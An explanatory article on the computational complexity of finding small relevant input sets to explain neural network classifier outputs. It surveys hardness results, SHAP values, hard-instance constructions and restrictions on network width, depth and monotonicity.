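# Restrictions on Neural Networks and Data That Could Make Explanations Computable

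## The search for relevant inputs and why it is hard

Explainable artificial intelligence studies why machine-learning models give the answers they do. Much of this work concerns neural network classifiers, which sort images, texts or medical records into classes. Such a network combines thousands of input numbers to produce an answer, but gives no reasons for it. One basic way to explain an answer is to separate the inputs that determined it from those that made no difference.

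Many programs try to find the inputs relevant to a network's output, usually by scoring every pixel or word for importance. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, addresses whether any program can do this with a guarantee. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows polynomially, here with the size of the network and the number of inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) showed that finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a network's output is intractable, and so is finding a set of roughly the right size.

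These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network and every input, but one may still exist for a narrower family. A restriction defines such a family by a property of the network, the inputs or both. Since 2021, the question has been which restrictions would make explanations computable while still fitting the networks that people train.

### Circuits and networks

Wäldchen and colleagues work with the simplest sort of classifier, a Boolean function Φ that takes d bits and returns one bit. A Boolean circuit computes such a function with AND, OR and NOT gates. Their example has three inputs:

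Φ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃)

The output is 1 if the first two bits are both 1, and also if the third bit is 0.

A small neural network computes the same function. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each one adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not, so that ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Two neurons form the first layer:

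h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₃)

The network's output is 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂). When the inputs are bits, h₁ equals 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so it acts as an AND gate. h₂ flips x₃, so it acts as a NOT gate. The output equals 0 only if h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so it acts as an OR gate on h₁ and h₂. Every weight and bias in the network is −1, 0 or 1.

Because these gates are enough to build any circuit, every circuit has an equivalent ReLU network of similar width and depth. A fast method for explaining every ReLU network would therefore also explain every circuit, so if no fast method exists for circuits, none exists for ReLU networks.

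### Relevant sets

For a classifier Φ and an input x, we can hold some bits of x fixed and set each of the others by flipping a fair coin. If the output almost never changes, the fixed bits account for the answer.

The formal definition puts a number on "almost never". Let S be a set of inputs, and let y be a random string that agrees with x on S. Then S is a relevant set, or more exactly a δ-relevant set, if

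P( Φ(y) = Φ(x) | yₛ = xₛ ) ≥ δ

where yₛ and xₛ stand for the parts of y and x that lie in S. The full set of inputs meets this condition for every δ, since it leaves nothing to chance. The interesting sets are small ones with δ close to 1. At δ = 1 exactly, the output cannot change whatever values the other inputs take, and the set is a sufficient reason. Some papers use "probabilistic sufficient reason" or "certificate" for what is here a relevant set.

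Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a function on eight-bit strings that returns 1 if the string contains three zeros in a row. The string 01000010 has zeros in places 3 to 6, so the output is 1. Bits 3, 4 and 5 form a sufficient reason, and so do bits 4, 5 and 6. If fewer than three bits are fixed, the output depends on the coin flips that set the remaining bits, and counting the possible strings gives the exact probability of each output.

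| Bits held fixed | Chance that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.38 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.78 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |

If δ is 0.75, two bits are enough, but no single bit exceeds 0.59. Bits 4 and 5 together qualify, as do bits 3 and 4. If δ is 0.78, bits 4 and 5 no longer qualify, so the choice of threshold can change which inputs count as the explanation.

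The table also shows that fixing more inputs can make a set less relevant. Fixing bit 3 alone keeps the output at 1 with probability 0.59. Fixing bit 2 as well lowers that to 0.38, because bit 2 is a 1 and blocks any run of zeros that would have reached bit 3 from the left. Complexity theorists say that relevance is not monotone. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, a photograph contains a cat and a dog, and a set of pixels that covers the cat supports the label "cat" less well if it also covers the dog.

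"Smallest" can have two meanings. A relevant set is minimum-size if no other relevant set has fewer inputs, and subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is relevant. In the three-input circuit above, for the input (1, 1, 0) and δ = 1, fixing x₃ alone guarantees the output, and so does fixing x₁ and x₂ together. Both sets are subset-minimal because neither contains a smaller relevant set, but only the set with x₃ alone is minimum-size. On larger functions, a subset-minimal set can be much larger than a minimum-size one.

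Wäldchen and colleagues claim that a good explanation should contain a small relevant set, though such a set is not a full explanation for a human reader and they do not present it as one. Their reason is that a reader should be able to infer that the classification would very probably stay the same if only these inputs were held fixed. Practical methods already aim at something close to this. Anchors, an explanation method from 2018, looks for a rule that keeps the output unchanged with probability at least δ and applies to as many inputs as possible. If the rule fixes certain bits and the remaining bits are uniformly random, the rule with the widest coverage is the one that fixes the fewest bits.

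### Choosing a set and checking it

The search is hard for two separate reasons. One is the number of possible sets. There are 2^d subsets of d inputs, and limiting their size helps only a little, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten inputs from a hundred. This kind of difficulty is characteristic of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

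Checking a set of inputs is also hard, because it requires working out what share of the possible completions leaves the output unchanged. Fixing three of eight bits leaves 32 completions, while a hundred free bits give about 10^30. The complexity class PP captures counting problems of this kind. A PP question asks whether more than half of all possible coin-flip sequences lead to "yes". The majority may depend on a single sequence, so checking a few sequences cannot settle the question.

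Combining choice and counting gives the class NP^PP. It contains the problems a computer could solve by guessing a candidate and then calling an imaginary subroutine that answers any PP question in one step.

### What Wäldchen and colleagues proved

For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete, meaning that the problem belongs to NP^PP and every other problem in that class can be translated into it in polynomial time. An earlier version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), proved this only for δ of at least one half. Planning under uncertainty, where a robot or a program must choose actions whose effects are partly random, is complete for the same class.

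The proof starts from E-Maj-Sat, which was already known to be NP^PP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some setting of a formula's first k variables makes the formula true for more than half of all settings of the rest. This is hard to translate into a question about relevant sets because E-Maj-Sat allows any values for the first k variables, whereas an explanation can only fix an input at the value it already has.

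The solution is to give each of the k variables a twin. In the constructed input, the original variable is 0 and its twin is 1, so fixing the original means choosing 0 and fixing the twin means choosing 1. Whenever some variable differs from its twin, an extra random bit flips the output half the time, so those cases split evenly between yes and no and cannot change the majority. Further steps prevent a solver from gaining anything by fixing other inputs and shift the threshold from one half to any chosen δ.

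Part of this hardness comes from demanding too much precision. In practice, it rarely matters whether the output stays the same with probability 0.9000 or 0.8999. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define a version of the problem with a gap γ. The answer must be "yes" if some set of at most k inputs is δ-relevant, and "no" if no such set is even (δ − γ)-relevant. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

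Sampling then takes care of the check:

- Draw n = ⌈2 ln 3 / γ²⌉ random completions of the candidate set and run the classifier on each.
- Accept the set if the share of runs with an unchanged output is at least δ − γ/2, the midpoint between the two thresholds.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, limits the chance of a wrong verdict to e^(−nγ²/2), which is at most one third for this n. A gap of 0.1 requires 220 runs, and a gap of 0.01 requires 21,973. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs, though each run takes longer on a larger network. Greater certainty also takes little computation. By the same bound, 2,764 runs bring the chance of error below one in a million when γ is 0.1.

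BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. With the gap in place, the complexity of searching for a relevant set falls from NP^PP to NP^BPP. Counting is no longer an obstacle, but there are still exponentially many sets to choose from.

Settling for a set that is merely close to the smallest does little to ease that choice. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor d^(1−α) of the minimum size, unless P = NP. Returning all d inputs already achieves a factor of d, so the theorem rules out nearly every useful guarantee. With α = ½ and 10,000 inputs, for example, the factor is 100. If the smallest set has 20 inputs, a method with that guarantee could still return 2,000. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can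 meet even this weak guarantee for all networks and input sizes.

The theorem holds with or without the gap. Some representations of Boolean functions, such as binary decision diagrams (branching charts that test one variable at a time), allow fast exact counting, but Wäldchen and colleagues point out that fast counting alone does not remove the obstacle to approximation. Their proof encodes a satisfiability problem in a classifier, so that choosing the inputs is hard even when checking a given choice is easy.

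### When the output must be certain

Sufficient reasons, the case δ = 1, require no counting, because a single completion that changes the output refutes a proposed one. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, which is why Wäldchen and colleagues leave δ = 1 out of their completeness theorem. Finding a small sufficient reason is still hard, and researchers have known since the 1990s that it is hard for NP^coNP, the class that combines a guess with a coNP check.

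Requiring certainty (δ = 1) has the advantage of making relevance monotone, since adding inputs to a set that guarantees the output cannot undo the guarantee. A simple procedure can therefore find a subset-minimal sufficient reason. It starts with all inputs and removes them one at a time, keeping any input whose removal would break the guarantee. The result is subset-minimal because, by monotonicity, if no single input can be removed, no group can be either. The procedure takes polynomial time for decision trees, where each check is fast, but for neural networks each check is a hard problem.

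When δ is below 1, the procedure can stop too early, at a set from which no single input can be removed but several together could be. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) attribute the difficulty of computing probabilistic explanations largely to this loss of monotonicity. They cite a 2022 proof that finding even a subset-minimal relevant set is NP-hard for decision trees, which people usually regard as the readable alternative to neural networks. Requiring high probability instead of certainty therefore makes explanations more flexible but, for some models, harder to compute.

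The reason to give up certainty is that it tends to produce useless explanations. An attacker can often change an image classifier's output by altering one small region, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed for this purpose. A sufficient reason has to rule out every such change, so Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that it will cover a large part of the image, however small the object is.

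### SHAP values

Many practitioners use scores instead of sets. A SHAP value gives each input its average contribution to the output over all sets of other inputs. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit among players, to the inputs of a model. If ν(S) is the worth of a set S, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S) )

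where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The weights correspond to adding the inputs one by one in a random order and recording how much the worth rises when i arrives. For classifiers, a common choice of ν(S) is the average output with S fixed minus the average output with nothing fixed.

Wäldchen and colleagues note that ν also determines whether a set is relevant, since S is δ-relevant exactly when ν(S) plus the average output with nothing fixed lies within 1 − δ of the actual output Φ(x). SHAP values use ν to divide credit among individual inputs, while the search for a relevant set uses it to find one small group that achieves a given value.

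The three-input circuit shows this difference. At the input (1, 1, 0), the SHAP values are 5/24 for x₃ and 2/24 each for x₁ and x₂. They add up to 3/8, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 5/8. The scores correctly rank x₃ first, since it can determine the output alone, but they don't indicate that x₁ and x₂ together can also determine it.

Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute. The problem is #P-hard in general, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than just deciding whether one exists. Efficient approximation algorithms exist in some cases, but the theorem on approximation rules them out for minimum-size relevant sets in general.

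### Where the assumptions stand at the end of 2026

The approximation theorem depends on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved after a year in which AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than any polynomial, and that it does not extend to NP problems in general. In November, both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result does not settle P versus NP, and whether #P problems have polynomial-time algorithms also remains unknown, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). After both results, Scott Aaronson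 put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A separate question is whether P equals BPP, which would mean that fast algorithms never need randomness. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists, among the October results, a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The proof concerns memory, not time, so it does not settle whether P equals BPP.

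For relevant sets, the approximation theorem therefore still depends, as it did in 2021, on an unproven assumption that few theorists doubt. If a deterministic check could replace the sampling with a similar amount of computation, the gapped problem would move from NP^BPP into NP but remain NP-hard.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not mean that every network is hard to explain. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. Programs that decide satisfiability are the usual example.

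### The call for restrictions that depend on data

Wäldchen and colleagues drew a similar distinction at the end of their paper. They wrote that guarantees are out of reach as long as networks can represent arbitrary logical functions, so the problem has to become narrower. They rejected the obvious restriction, limiting the number of layers or the size of the weights, because their hard instances already fit into networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights. Limits tight enough to exclude those instances would, in their words, "go against the idea of neural networks".

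Wäldchen and colleagues saw one remaining option, which was to restrict networks and inputs in subtler ways tied to the structure of the training data. The idea has some appeal because their hard instances are networks wired by hand to encode a logical puzzle, whereas a trained network gets its weights from examples and may never come to resemble those instances. But this has not been proved. They named no specific property of data that would make the search tractable, and they judged that such restrictions were "not yet well enough understood". In the meantime, they recommended heuristics with thorough numerical testing, and offered one of their own in a companion paper.

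## What the hard cases look like

The hand-wired networks used to prove the approximation theorem are all built by turning a logic formula into a classifier. Unless P = NP, a restriction can make small relevant sets easy to find only if it excludes the difficult networks built this way.

The formulas come from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Each formula is a list of clauses joined by AND, and each clause joins variables or negated variables by OR. A formula with ten variables has 1,024 settings, few enough to try one by one, but each additional variable doubles the number. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so an explanation algorithm that could solve it quickly would prove that P = NP.

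### Turning a formula into a classifier

Since an explanation cannot change the value of an input, the recipe has to make "held fixed" stand for true and "left random" stand for false. Wäldchen and colleagues do this by replacing each variable zᵢ of the formula with a conjunction of q inputs, its copies:

zᵢ = cᵢ,₁ AND cᵢ,₂ AND … AND cᵢ,q

Every copy is 1 in the input to be explained. Fixing all q copies makes the variable true. Leaving them all random makes it true only with probability 2^(−q), the chance that q coin flips all come up 1.

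The recipe then adds a long conjunction of M new inputs, joined to the formula by OR:

Φ′ = Φ(z₁, …, z_d) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v_M)

These padding inputs are also 1 in the explained input, so that input is all ones. The long conjunction is true there, and the output is 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. This matters because whoever builds the classifier does not yet know if it is satisfiable. All M padding inputs together always work as a fallback explanation, and the recipe makes M very large.

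Suppose the formula has d = 10 variables, the threshold δ is 0.9 and the gap γ is 0.1. Let α be 0.5, so that the algorithm under test guarantees a set within a factor of the square root of the number of inputs. The sizes are then as follows:

- Each variable gets q = ⌈log₂(d / (1 − δ))⌉ = ⌈log₂ 100⌉ = 7 copies, which makes k = 70 copies in all.
- A small correction for the gap is p = ⌊log₂(1 / (δ − γ))⌋ + 1 = 1.
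- The main part of the padding, m, is the larger of 2k(k^(1−α) + p^(1−α)) and (2k)^(1/α) + 1, rounded up. The two values are about 1,311 and exactly 19,601, so m = 19,601.
- The padding has M = m + p = 19,602 inputs, and the classifier has 19,672.

### From 70 inputs to 19,602

If the formula is satisfiable, we can take a setting that satisfies it and fix all copies of the variables that are true in that setting. This uses at most 70 inputs. The other variables should come out false, and each comes out true with probability 1/128. The chance that any of them does is at most 10/128, or about 8%, so the output stays at 1 with probability at least 92%, and the set of fixed inputs is 0.9-relevant.

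If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 only when every padding input is 1. Leaving even one padding input free cuts the probability of that output to 50%, which is below the 80% minimum the gap allows, so only sets that contain all 19,602 padding inputs qualify.

An algorithm with the square-root guarantee may return up to √19,672, or about 140, times the minimum number of inputs. It would return at most 9,818 inputs (70 times that factor) on a satisfiable formula and at least 19,602 on an unsatisfiable one. Checking whether it returned more than 19,601 inputs would therefore decide satisfiability, an NP-hard problem, even if its explanations were far larger than necessary.

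The weaker the guarantee the proof has to rule out, the more padding it needs. For α = 0.1, the same ten variables require about 3 × 10^21 inputs. That number still grows polynomially with the size of the formula, which is all the theorem requires, but no real network is that large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each were one binary input, the recipe with α = 0.5 would have room for a formula of only 24 variables, and a laptop can try all 17 million settings of those variables. The theorem therefore does not show that a square-root guarantee is infeasible at this size. Ruling out stronger guarantees takes much less padding. For a guarantee within a factor of ten, the padding has to be only about ten times as large as the set of copies, so 150,528 inputs can hold a formula of 977 variables, which is far too many to try every setting.

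### What is unnatural about these classifiers

A formula that is true when all its variables are false is easy to identify with one evaluation, so the difficult formulas are false in that case. On a random input, all ten variables are false with probability (127/128)^10, or about 92%, so the classifier outputs 0 on at least 92% of random inputs. The output to be explained is a 1.

The explained input is also just one of 2^19,672 equally likely strings, so the proof does not rule out algorithms that succeed on most inputs and fail on a few. The proof relies on fair coin flips to fill in the free inputs, and another distribution would change the figures.

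The output at the explained input is also easy to change. One evaluation is enough to check whether the formula is true when all its variables are true, so the difficult formulas are false there too. For these formulas, changing any one padding input from 1 to 0 changes the output, so 19,602 of the 19,672 strings that differ from the explained input in one place get the opposite answer.

Some of these oddities can be removed without making the problem any easier, so ruling them out would not help as a restriction. One example is that the output is rarely 1. Suppose we add an extra input that reverses the classifier's output when the extra input is 1, and set it to 0 in the string to be explained. The new classifier outputs 0 and 1 equally often on random inputs. Every 0.8-relevant set must contain the extra input, because if it is left random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The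 smallest set therefore grows by one input, and finding it is as hard as before.

Negating some of the inputs before they enter the classifier can also move the hard case from the all-ones string to any other string, including the bits of a real photograph. So for any photograph, someone could build a network whose output on it is hard to explain. If the network can be arbitrary, requiring natural inputs is not enough. A restriction also has to limit the network, or the relation between the network and its inputs.

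### Adding inputs can undo an explanation

The construction also depends on relevance not being monotone, so fixing more inputs can make a relevant set stop being relevant. Suppose the only setting that satisfies the formula makes z₁ true and the other nine variables false. Fixing the seven copies of z₁ keeps the output at 1 with probability 93%. Each copy of z₂ we also fix doubles the chance that z₂ is true. Fixing two copies lowers the probability that the output stays at 1 to 91%, and fixing three lowers it to 88%, so the set is no longer 0.9-relevant. Fixing all seven makes the formula false and the output almost certainly 0. The copies of z₂ have the same effect as the dog's pixels in the photograph of a cat and a dog.

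Wäldchen and colleagues call this property essential to their proof. If adding inputs could never reduce relevance, fixing all 70 copies would work for every satisfiable formula, and a single evaluation with all variables true would settle satisfiability. A restriction that made relevance monotone would exclude this construction, but it would not be enough to make minimum-size sets easy to find, because the problem is still hard at δ = 1, where relevance is already monotone.

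Subset-minimal sets offer little help on these classifiers. If the simple procedure that removes one input at a time starts with the copies, it discards all 70 because the fixed padding guarantees the output. It then has to keep every padding input, since freeing any one lowers the probability to 54% or less. The resulting set of 19,602 inputs is subset-minimal, but for a satisfiable formula it is at least 280 times as large as the smallest relevant set.

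The removal procedure seems to work better on simpler classifiers. In the experiments of *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), it rarely stopped too early, and the sets it found were nearly always subset-minimal. However, the paper's worked examples are decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision diagrams, and the paper reports that exact methods of this kind do not scale to neural networks.

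Bassan and colleagues proved that relevance also becomes monotone when it is averaged over all inputs, but the resulting set describes the network's general behaviour and does not explain an individual output.

### Why limits on depth and weights do not help

Even tight limits on depth and weights, which Wäldchen and colleagues rejected, leave room for the recipe. The ReLU gates of the three-input circuit, extended to any number of inputs, build the whole classifier in six layers:

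| Layer | What its neurons compute | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the negation of each input y | ReLU(1 − y) |
| 2 | each variable zᵢ, and the long conjunction w | ReLU(1 − sum of the negated inputs) |
| 3 | the negation of each variable | ReLU(1 − zᵢ) |
| 4 | for each clause, 1 if the clause is false | ReLU(1 − sum of its variables and negated variables) |
| 5 | the value s of the formula | ReLU(1 − number of false clauses) |
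| 6 | 1 if s and w are both 0 | ReLU(1 − s − w) |

The output is 1 minus the value of the last layer. When a later layer uses a value from an earlier one, a neuron passes it on, since ReLU leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. Adding variables or clauses to the formula makes the network wider but not deeper, so a limit of six layers excludes none of the hard cases.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) also note, in a footnote to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, that constant depth and a polynomial number of neurons are enough. For circuits in general, a proof in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) replaces each gate with a ReLU unit two layers deep and two neurons wide, which only doubles the depth.

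### Four tests for a restriction

Researchers in other fields have also looked for conditions that make an NP-hard problem easy in practice. One such problem is clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups. Most standard versions are NP-hard, yet people cluster data every day. In *Clustering is Easy When ... What?*, Ben-David (2015) listed four requirements for a condition that would explain this. Realistic data should satisfy the condition, it should permit an efficient algorithm with a guarantee, and there should be an efficient way to test whether a dataset satisfies it. The guarantee should also cover an algorithm already in common use.

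His first three requirements carry over to neural networks. A further one is necessary because people can train a network to satisfy a restriction, possibly at some cost in accuracy. This gives four tests:

- Do trained networks satisfy the restriction?
- Can anyone check that a given network satisfies it?
- Does it give an algorithm with a guarantee?
- Does the network stay useful?

Whether real cases satisfy a condition often depends on numbers hidden in the proof. Several of the conditions that Ben-David reviewed sound plausible, such as the requirement that clusters be well separated. But for one version of this condition, the known proof of an efficient algorithm required the shortest distance between two cluster centres to be at least 200 times the average distance from a point to the centre of its cluster. He concluded that the theory was still far from explaining why clustering works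 in practice.

The same conditions were hard to check because they refer to the best possible clustering, which is NP-hard to find. A restriction on networks can have the same problem. For example, "every output has a relevant set of at most 20 inputs" is clear, but checking it directly would require solving the explanation problem first.

Satisfiability research shows that a structural property can correlate with fast solving without guaranteeing it. Industrial formulas tend to have community structure, meaning their variables form groups with many clauses within each group and few between groups. Solvers tend to run faster on formulas with more of this structure. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. A correlation between a network's structure and the speed of an explanation method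 would likewise not guarantee that the method is fast in the worst case.

Later measurements also weakened the case that community structure explains solver speed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, timed a modern solver on 766 families of formulas from hardware verification, with 100 sizes in each family. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster than linearly but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 were unclassified. Community structure was equally strong in the linear and exponential families, so it could not explain the difference in growth.

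A newer property, the proofdoor, did better. It is a sequence of intermediate conclusions, each of which summarises what a solver has learned from the parts of the formula it has already processed. A companion paper proved that formulas with small proofdoors have proofs of polynomial size, which an idealised solver can find efficiently. Zhang and colleagues found that the solver usually derived small proofdoors in the linear families and typically did not in the exponential ones. Earlier candidates mostly described how a formula's variables and clauses connect, whereas a proofdoor also reflects how the solver reasons. This is encouraging for the study of explanations because it shows that a condition can be backed by a theorem and also fit real cases well, though satisfiability researchers took more than three decades to find one.

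The test of usefulness excludes trivial successes, such as a network that gives the same output on every input. That network satisfies almost any restriction, and even the empty set explains its output, but it is useless. This test can conflict with the need for a guarantee, as it does with limits on depth and weights. Such limits are easy to check, but loose ones permit the hard cases, and very tight ones exclude many of the functions that make neural networks worth training.

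## Limits on the shape of the network

Besides depth and weight size, a network's shape has other features that are easy to check, such as the number of neurons in each layer, the number of inputs to each neuron and the signs of the weights. Some limits on these features lead to fast algorithms with guarantees, but each algorithm covers only certain kinds of explanation, and most of the networks it applies to are much narrower or simpler than the ones people use.

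### Trees, linear models and layered networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three families of classifiers with binary inputs. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees, never test the same variable twice on a path. Linear classifiers, also called perceptrons, add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold. ReLU networks add hidden layers of neurons between the inputs and the output.

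| Task | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest inputs whose change alters the output | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find a minimum-size sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP^coNP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions that give output 1 | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

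The table supports the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models. Trees and linear models are each easier for one of the tasks, so the table does not rank one above the other.

The three-input circuit from earlier shows why minimum-size sufficient reasons are easy to find for linear classifiers. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ is at least 0, so a single linear neuron can compute it. At the input (1, 1, 0), the total is 2. Freeing x₁ or x₂ can lower the total by 1, and freeing x₃ can lower it by 2, whatever the values of the other inputs. We can therefore find a minimum-size sufficient reason by freeing the inputs with the smallest possible drops first, as long as those drops add up to no more than 2. This frees x₁ and x₂, and leaves x₃ = 0 as the sufficient reason.

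Counting completions is harder because the weights can be long numbers. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every set of inputs has a different total, and the number of totals doubles with each input. With small integer weights, many sets share a total, so a table of totals is enough to count the sets in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues proved that small integer weights do not help in the same way once a network has hidden layers.

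All of Barceló and colleagues' hardness results for ReLU networks hold for a small, fixed number of layers, so the usual complexity classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. To do so, they used parameterised complexity, which measures running time in terms of both the problem's size n and a second number k, the parameter, which may be small in practice. A problem is in FPT, or fixed-parameter tractable, if some algorithm solves it in time g(k) × n^c, where the power c does not depend on k. It is in XP if the power may grow with k. For n = 784 and k = 10, 2^k × n² is about 630 million steps, whereas n^k is about 9 × 10^28.

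One result on depth concerns the smallest change that alters the output, in networks whose weights have few digits. If a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strict, meaning that each level contains problems that the level below does not, then finding this change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. More generally, it is easier with 3t + 3 layers than with 9t + 27. However, even the six-layer problem is hard for the lowest level of the hierarchy, and the theorem does not cover sufficient reasons or relevant sets. The result is some evidence that depth makes explanation harder, but it gives no reason to expect a fast algorithm for shallow networks.

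### Counting through a narrow network

Width matters more than depth in at least one setting. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarised neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs can only be −1 or +1. Each neuron counts the inputs that agree with their weights and fires when the count reaches a threshold R. An input agrees with its weight if the input is on and the weight is +1, or the input is off and the weight is −1.

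For exact SHAP values on these networks, they proved that:

- the problem is NP-hard even if the depth is a constant, and a single hidden layer is enough to make it hard;
- it is in XP with the width as the parameter, so it takes polynomial time for any fixed width;
- it is in FPT if the parameters are the width and the largest threshold.

The hardness proof turns a satisfiability formula with three variables per clause into a network with one hidden neuron per clause. Each hidden neuron reads the three variables of its clause and fires if at least one of them makes the clause true. The output neuron fires if all the hidden neurons do, so the network computes the formula.

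Anyone who could compute SHAP values could then count the settings that satisfy the formula, because subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the actual output gives the average output. For the three-input circuit, that average is 5/8, so 5 of the 8 settings give output 1. Counting the satisfying settings of a formula is #P-hard, so computing SHAP values is too. The network in this proof is shallow but wide, since it needs one hidden neuron for each clause in the formula.

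For narrow networks, Marzouk and colleagues avoid going through the completions one by one. Their construction works like a machine that reads the inputs in order:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has a counter that starts at 0.
2. For each input, the counter of every neuron whose weight agrees with it goes up by 1. A counter that has reached its neuron's threshold stays there, since the neuron will fire whatever comes next.
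3. After the last input, the counters show which neurons in the first layer fire. A table then gives the network's output for each pattern of firing neurons.

When some inputs are random, the algorithm keeps a probability for every combination of counter values. A fixed input moves each combination's probability to one new combination, and a random bit splits it between two. Many ways of filling in the random inputs lead to the same counter values, so the algorithm can treat them together.

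A SHAP value also requires a sum over all sets of the other inputs, and with 784 inputs there are 2^783 such sets. But the weight of a set in the SHAP formula depends only on its size, so the algorithm can let each input be either fixed or random and count how many are fixed. Keeping this count multiplies the number of combinations by at most 784.

Marzouk and colleagues write each reading step as a small table of numbers. These tables form a chain called a tensor train. Many processors can share the work by multiplying neighbouring tables in pairs, which reduces a chain of 784 tables to one in ten rounds. The method also allows several ways of drawing the random inputs besides independent coin flips.

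Whether this is practical depends on the number of counter combinations. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a counter without a cap can take 785 values, from 0 to 784, while a counter that stops at 5 can take only six.

| Neurons in the first layer | Counters stop at | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 784 | about 480 million |
| 3 | 5 | 216 |
| 10 | 784 | about 9 × 10^28 |
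| 10 | 5 | about 60 million |

The width is the exponent in every row. Bounded width alone gives only XP because the base grows with the number of inputs. Adding a cap makes the base independent of the number of inputs, which puts the problem in FPT.

The theorem is stated in terms of the width of the whole network, but only the first hidden layer has counters. The table in step 3 has 8 entries for three neurons and 1,024 for ten. Filling each entry takes one run of the remaining layers, so those layers can be wide without adding much work.

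But the weights have to be simple. Marzouk and colleagues point out that exact SHAP values are intractable even for a single neuron with binary inputs and a sigmoid output, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Counting takes too long for such a neuron because its running total can take exponentially many values, as in a linear classifier with long weights. A narrow network with high-precision weights is therefore not easy to explain in this sense.

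The same chain of tables can check a relevant set exactly, because it gives the share of completions that leave the output unchanged. Choosing the set can still be hard, as it is for decision trees.

### Monotonic networks

A network is monotonic if raising an input can never lower the output. This is a natural requirement for some tasks, such as loan decisions, where a bank may want to ensure that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

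Monotonicity makes sufficient reasons easy to check. If the output is 1, setting all the free inputs to their lowest values gives the lowest possible output, so a single run of the network shows whether the fixed inputs guarantee a 1. The procedure that removes one input at a time then needs only one run per input. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) uses this to give a fast algorithm that finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason for any monotonic classifier, regardless of its internal structure.

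Finding a minimum-size sufficient reason remains hard for monotonic networks. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-complete when the networks use step neurons, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. Their network has one input per set and one hidden neuron per element. A hidden neuron fires if at least one set containing its element is on, and the output neuron fires if all the hidden neurons do. When every input is 1, a sufficient reason is a choice of sets that covers all the elements. Monotonicity still helps somewhat, since the problem for general networks is NP^coNP-complete.

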